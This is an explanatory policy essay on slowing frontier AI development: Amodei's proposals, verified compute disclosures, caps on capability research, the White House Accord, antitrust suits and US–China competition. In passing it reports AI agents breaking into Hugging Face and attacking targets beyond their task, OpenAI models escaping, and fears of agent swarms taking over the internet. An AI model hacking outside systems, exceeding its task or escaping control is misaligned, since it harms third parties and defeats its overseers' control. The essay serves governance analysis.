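In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because models were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

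Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Developers would spend the time on better operations, alignment, interpretability and testing, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. He favoured checkpoints over an open-ended pause. Once a model reached a certain capability, its developer would need evidence of specific safety properties before taking it further.

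His plan had three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with their governments' support. Finally, those governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. It has a reason to hold back on the others, because in Gan's model of the race, limiting one developer reduces risk only 27% as much as applying the same limit to all three.

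Sam Altman agreed the same day that developers needed to pace frontier development, and promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI on similar terms. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, also expressed support. The next day, Altman added that developers could begin without waiting for legislation or an exemption from competition law, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*.

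According to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*, Mark Zuckerberg opposed an industry-wide slowdown, arguing that developers already have strong incentives to make their systems safe. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns without asking rivals to do the same. His argument works for faults that would drive away Meta's own customers, but it is much weaker for accidents that mostly harm other people.

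President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as rejecting the slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins".

### How far would Anthropic go alone?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and rules for pacing the frontier. Under his proposal, regulators could block a model that passed certain capability thresholds without safeguards to match.

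Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. The company had moved more than 100 employees from capability teams to alignment and security, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. Both of OpenAI's pauses followed an escape, so Anthropic's delay is the clearest known case of a frontier developer slowing down as a precaution. It began in the month of Anthropic's IPO, when the company could easily afford it.

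But Anthropic is asking for much longer delays by law than it has accepted voluntarily. It now waits 14 days before it lets a newly trained frontier model help with capability research on the next one. Amodei wants Congress to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long. Anthropic may have chosen 14 days partly as a trial. Still, the gap gives a rough idea of how much caution a leading developer thinks it must give up while its rivals remain free to race.

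### What would a compute disclosure contain?

Outsiders can't check a promise like the 14-day wait unless they know what all of Anthropic's chips are doing. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) that developers regularly report how they use their compute and let outside auditors verify the reports. He argues that almost any rule on pace needs these disclosures, because a developer could otherwise break it using unmonitored chips.

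Dean and Larsen worked out the details a week later. A developer would first log every job its chips ran. Each entry would give the hours of chip time, the type of chip, when the job ran and who started it. For research, the log would also identify the code, the data and any AI agent that launched the job. For customers' requests, it would record the model, the amount of text processed and whether the results were used in training. Auditors could see a customer's conversations only if the customer had allowed the developer to keep them.

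The developer would then convert the hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and classify each job. AI systems would do much of the classification and people would do the rest. Mixed work would count as capability research. The developer would also estimate how much compute sat idle, including spare chips and new racks not yet in use.

A public report every two weeks would give the share of compute that went to each use, how the developer calculated it, the estimated error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the developer had classified as something other than capability research, with larger projects more likely to appear. Customers' data and the details of most research would stay private.

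If mislabelled projects used 10% of the compute in this category, a report's sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one. At 2%, the chance would be only 45% for one report but 91% over four. Readers would still have to recognise the mislabelled project from its description, which could be hard for work that improves both safety and capability.

Auditors would have to check that the compute they could see went to the uses the developer claimed, and look for compute they couldn't see. They could check the claimed uses largely from records. Ruling out hidden compute would be harder, because complete records for one data centre don't show whether the developer is using another.

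Developers could game the disclosures, and would have more reason to once a limit depended on the numbers. Dean and Larsen think their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown under that pressure, but that further measures could keep the error to about 6%. They also want developers to publish the figures in documents where the law punishes false statements, first in the safety frameworks that California requires and later in financial reports. A chief executive who might be liable for a wrong number would have a strong reason to check it.

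If the error is 6 percentage points of total compute, it matters far more for small figures than for large ones. A developer that reported using 64% for capability research might really be using 70%, a small relative difference. But Anthropic's safety research used an estimated 4% of its compute in the first half of 2026, and the same error could raise that figure to 10% or reduce it to zero.

Disclosure might protect safety budgets even without a limit. Before accepting a job, recruits could see whether a developer had cut its safety compute, and a safety team that had been promised a fifth of the compute could prove that it hadn't received that share. Fortnightly reports would also help developers that wanted to slow down together. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, delay in noticing a rival's lead undermines restraint, and the reports would cut that delay from months to weeks. But they might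 show a trailing developer how close it was to the leader and encourage it to take more risk.

### Capping research on more capable models

Dean and Larsen would use the disclosures to move compute away from capability research. Their invented company shows how its chips might be used before and after such a change:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
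| Serving customers, with results used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that look for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The shift frees 46 percentage points of the company's compute. Customers get 32 of them, and safety classifiers and other research get 7 each. Capability research goes from using 16 times as much compute as other research to using less than twice as much.

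A cap of this kind would also reduce what a developer gives up when it uses compute for safety. Once it reached the limit, it could use another chip only for safety work or for customers, so choosing safety would reduce its revenue without setting it back in the race. The extra capacity for customers would also lower prices, so each chip would earn less. The developer could keep earning money to pay for its compute commitments, which it couldn't do if a pause left the chips idle. But it could still meet the cap without doing any more safety work.

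Dean and Larsen propose a cap of 15%, somewhat stricter than the one in their illustration. They roughly estimate that starting the cap in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI that improves AI) by one year.

Such a deep cut might delay capability research by only a year. A developer that cut capability research from 64% to 15% of its compute would keep less than a quarter of its capability compute. But if its total compute grew fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did through 2025, its capability compute would return to the original amount in about 12 and a half months. To hold it at the reduced amount, a regulator would have to lower the cap to below 4% after a year.

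Dean and Larsen say their proposed one-year delay is "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that time to set up something more durable.

A cap on all capability research has an advantage over a ban on large training runs, according to Lifland, because it also slows experiments. If developers stopped training big models but kept running experiments, they would accumulate better methods that they had not yet used. Someone could steal those methods during the ban, and capability might jump suddenly when it ended.

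### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Jensen Huang's Nvidia trains some models of its own, but its main interest in the matter is as the supplier of the others' chips. Each company promised four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and to stop them from hacking into other systems.
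2. An internal team to make sure that these controls work and to fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board to oversee the work and receive reports from the teams and auditors.

The Accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. It names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could both pass audits of very different rigour. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, and said it might make sense to turn the commitments into law as the technology develops. Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

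Zuckerberg, who had opposed a slowdown, welcomed the Accord as a significant positive step in a post reprinted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). His two positions are consistent because the Accord does not limit how fast Meta develops its models.

That is also Gan's main criticism. The audits can lower risk by making developers do more or better safety work, but each developer still gains as much as before from getting ahead. Even if the law made the four layers binding, each company would still decide how fast to develop AI.

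Gan may underrate the audits, since Gan's model doesn't represent how they work. Under the Accord, the board committee must make sure the company fixes any problems its auditors find. If a committee insisted on repairs before training could continue, as OpenAI did when its models escaped, the audit would slow development after all. But the company chooses its auditor and doesn't have to publish the findings, so a committee that let training continue would face little outside pressure.

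### Comparing four kinds of rule

Governments could protect safety spending directly, by requiring or subsidising it, or indirectly, by limiting capability research or inspecting the results.

| Rule | Incentive it changes | Who could most easily evade it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum safety share | Removes the savings from cutting safety work | Developers with many projects that could count as either safety or capability |
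| Cap on capability compute | Removes the gain from putting more chips into the race | Developers with compute that auditors can't see |
| Safety subsidy | Makes safety work cheaper | Developers that claim money for work they would have done anyway |
| Mandatory audits | Makes neglected safeguards more likely to come to light | Developers that can choose a lenient auditor or a narrow scope |

Requiring developers to devote a minimum share of their compute to safety is the most direct answer to falling safety budgets, but they could comply without slowing capability research. Suppose Dean and Larsen's company, which uses at most 4% of its compute for safety research, had to raise this to 10%. It could take the other six percentage points from the compute that serves customers and leave capability research at 64%. It could also count reliability work that it wanted for commercial reasons. The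 rule would protect research into the dangers of future models only if regulators defined safety narrowly enough to exclude most reliability work, and measured the compute used for safety much more accurately than Dean and Larsen expect auditors to.

Subsidies have a similar problem. Anthropic's safety compute costs roughly $700 million a year if the July week was typical. A government that paid half would spend $350 million before it got any additional safety work. Anthropic is also shorter of chips than of cash. The same $350 million would do more for outside researchers, who lack both money and chips. It would pay for 350 compute grants of $1 million each.

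The effect of an audit depends on what happens after the auditor finds a problem. In an earlier essay, Amodei compared AI models to airplanes, which must pass technical tests before manufacturers can sell them. An auditor with similar power to block a release, backed by a regulator, could impose a delay that the developer's managers had refused. If the auditor can only report to the board, the developer still decides whether to delay.

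Who pays for an evaluation also matters. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A firm that earns $200 million a year from one client has a lot to lose by offending it. A regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the auditor and charging the developer for the work.

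The rules would also affect developers differently:

| Rule | Smaller developers | Foreign developers | Open-weight developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum safety share | Cost in proportion to their compute, but with fewer chips to spare | Exempt unless they operate or sell in the country | Can't meet it by monitoring copies that users run themselves |
| Cap on capability compute | Harder to catch up, unless the rule exempts them | Gain ground if exempt | Same limit on training; models already published stay in use |
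| Safety subsidy | Most helpful, since they have the least cash | Probably ineligible | Could fund tests that earn them nothing |
| Mandatory audits | Fixed costs weigh more heavily | Must admit auditors if they want to sell | Testing has to come before release, because they can't recall a model |

Audits would be hardest on small companies. Accenture's $200 million a year is about 0.3% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but nearly twice what the Chinese developer Z.ai earned in 2025. A small developer would need a much cheaper audit, or an exemption until its models became dangerous enough to justify the cost.

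Legal liability could support any of these rules. In his November essay, Amodei argued that complying with regulation should not shield a developer from lawsuits over harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but doubts that lawsuits alone would be enough, because the incentives don't match the harm.

### Would an agreement to slow down break competition law?

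On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. They claim that the chief executives' public support for Amodei's essay amounted to an illegal agreement to slow down, which would give subscribers less for their money. They argue in their complaint that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

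The objection has some force, because companies that agree to improve their products more slowly can save money and avoid losing customers to one another, whether or not anyone is safer. Amodei recognised the problem in his first essay and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. According to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026), the waiver would let rival developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. It would therefore cover much more than sharing advice about how to contain an agent. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and proposes ways to structure safety talks in the meantime.

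A limit set by law would avoid most of this difficulty, because each developer would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with its rivals. Even the plaintiffs don't object to developers asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They also accept that a developer may slow down on its own. Under their argument, Anthropic could still publish how it uses its compute or postpone its next model.

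Without new legislation, developers would face less legal risk from joint safety standards than from joint limits on speed. Gan cites Department of Justice guidance under which regulators weigh the benefits of qualifying research ventures and standard-setting against any harm to competition, instead of treating them as automatically illegal. Under that approach, developers could probably agree on how to measure safety compute. A private agreement to cap capability research would be much riskier, because slower improvement is the harm the plaintiffs allege. Crowell & Moring warn that even the regular meetings promised in the Accord may raise competition concerns.

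### Would common rules protect the leaders?

Some critics think that Anthropic wants to slow the race because it is ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the winning company decide how to regulate the industry. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, argues that developers with large legal teams would end up writing the rules and shutting others out.

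Whether a cap would entrench the leaders depends on who has to follow it. Suppose that a leader has 100 units of compute and spends 64 on capability research, while a start-up has 10 units and spends 9:

| | Leader's capability compute | Start-up's capability compute | Leader's advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No cap | 64 | 9 | 7.1 times |
| 15% cap on both | 15 | 1.5 | 10 times |
| 15% cap on the leader only | 15 | 9 | 1.7 times |

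If the cap applies to everyone, the start-up can no longer make up for its lack of chips by concentrating on research, and it falls further behind. If only the largest developers have to comply, the start-up catches up much faster than it could without any rule. Exempting developers below a threshold of total compute would therefore answer most of the objection. The cap would still have to apply to a start-up once it came close to the frontier, because an exempt developer that overtook the leaders would bring back the race that the cap was meant to slow.

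The leaders would keep some advantages even with such a threshold. They already have the customers, and a cap would leave them more chips to serve those customers at lower prices. That would make it harder for a start-up to attract buyers with cheap access to an older model. Customers would benefit from the lower prices, at least until they needed the better models that the cap had delayed.

### Would American rules hand the lead to China?

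A US law would not slow a Chinese developer that trains its models in China. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei's November essay put American developers no more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones in most cases. If a 15% cap delayed American developers by a year and nobody else slowed down, they would lose that lead. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it.

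Amodei answers that the United States can lengthen its lead while slowing down, mainly by restricting exports of advanced chips to China. The leading Chinese firms already have much less money and compute than the American ones, so tighter controls could slow them considerably. But export controls and safety agreements work against each other. According to Alberto, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, rejected Amodei's first essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

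The two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a small step towards cooperation that Amodei welcomed. An agreement to limit capability research would require far more trust. Each government would want proof that the other had no hidden data centres, and neither would readily let foreign inspectors examine its most valuable technology. Negotiators could start from compute disclosure methods tested first on American companies, though inspectors in a rival state would have a much harder job than auditors who can ask a domestic court for help.

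A leader that slows down also loses less of its lead if its research helps its pursuers. Chinese developers can read what American companies publish and learn from the models they sell, and Lifland worries that China could steal methods that American developers had not yet used. A cap would leave fewer new methods to copy or steal, so Chinese progress would probably slow somewhat too. The size of that slowdown is uncertain, and it matters a great deal for a cap of 15%. If a one-year American delay set Chinese developers back six months, the American lead would shrink by six months, which would halve a 12-month lead and eliminate a six-month one.
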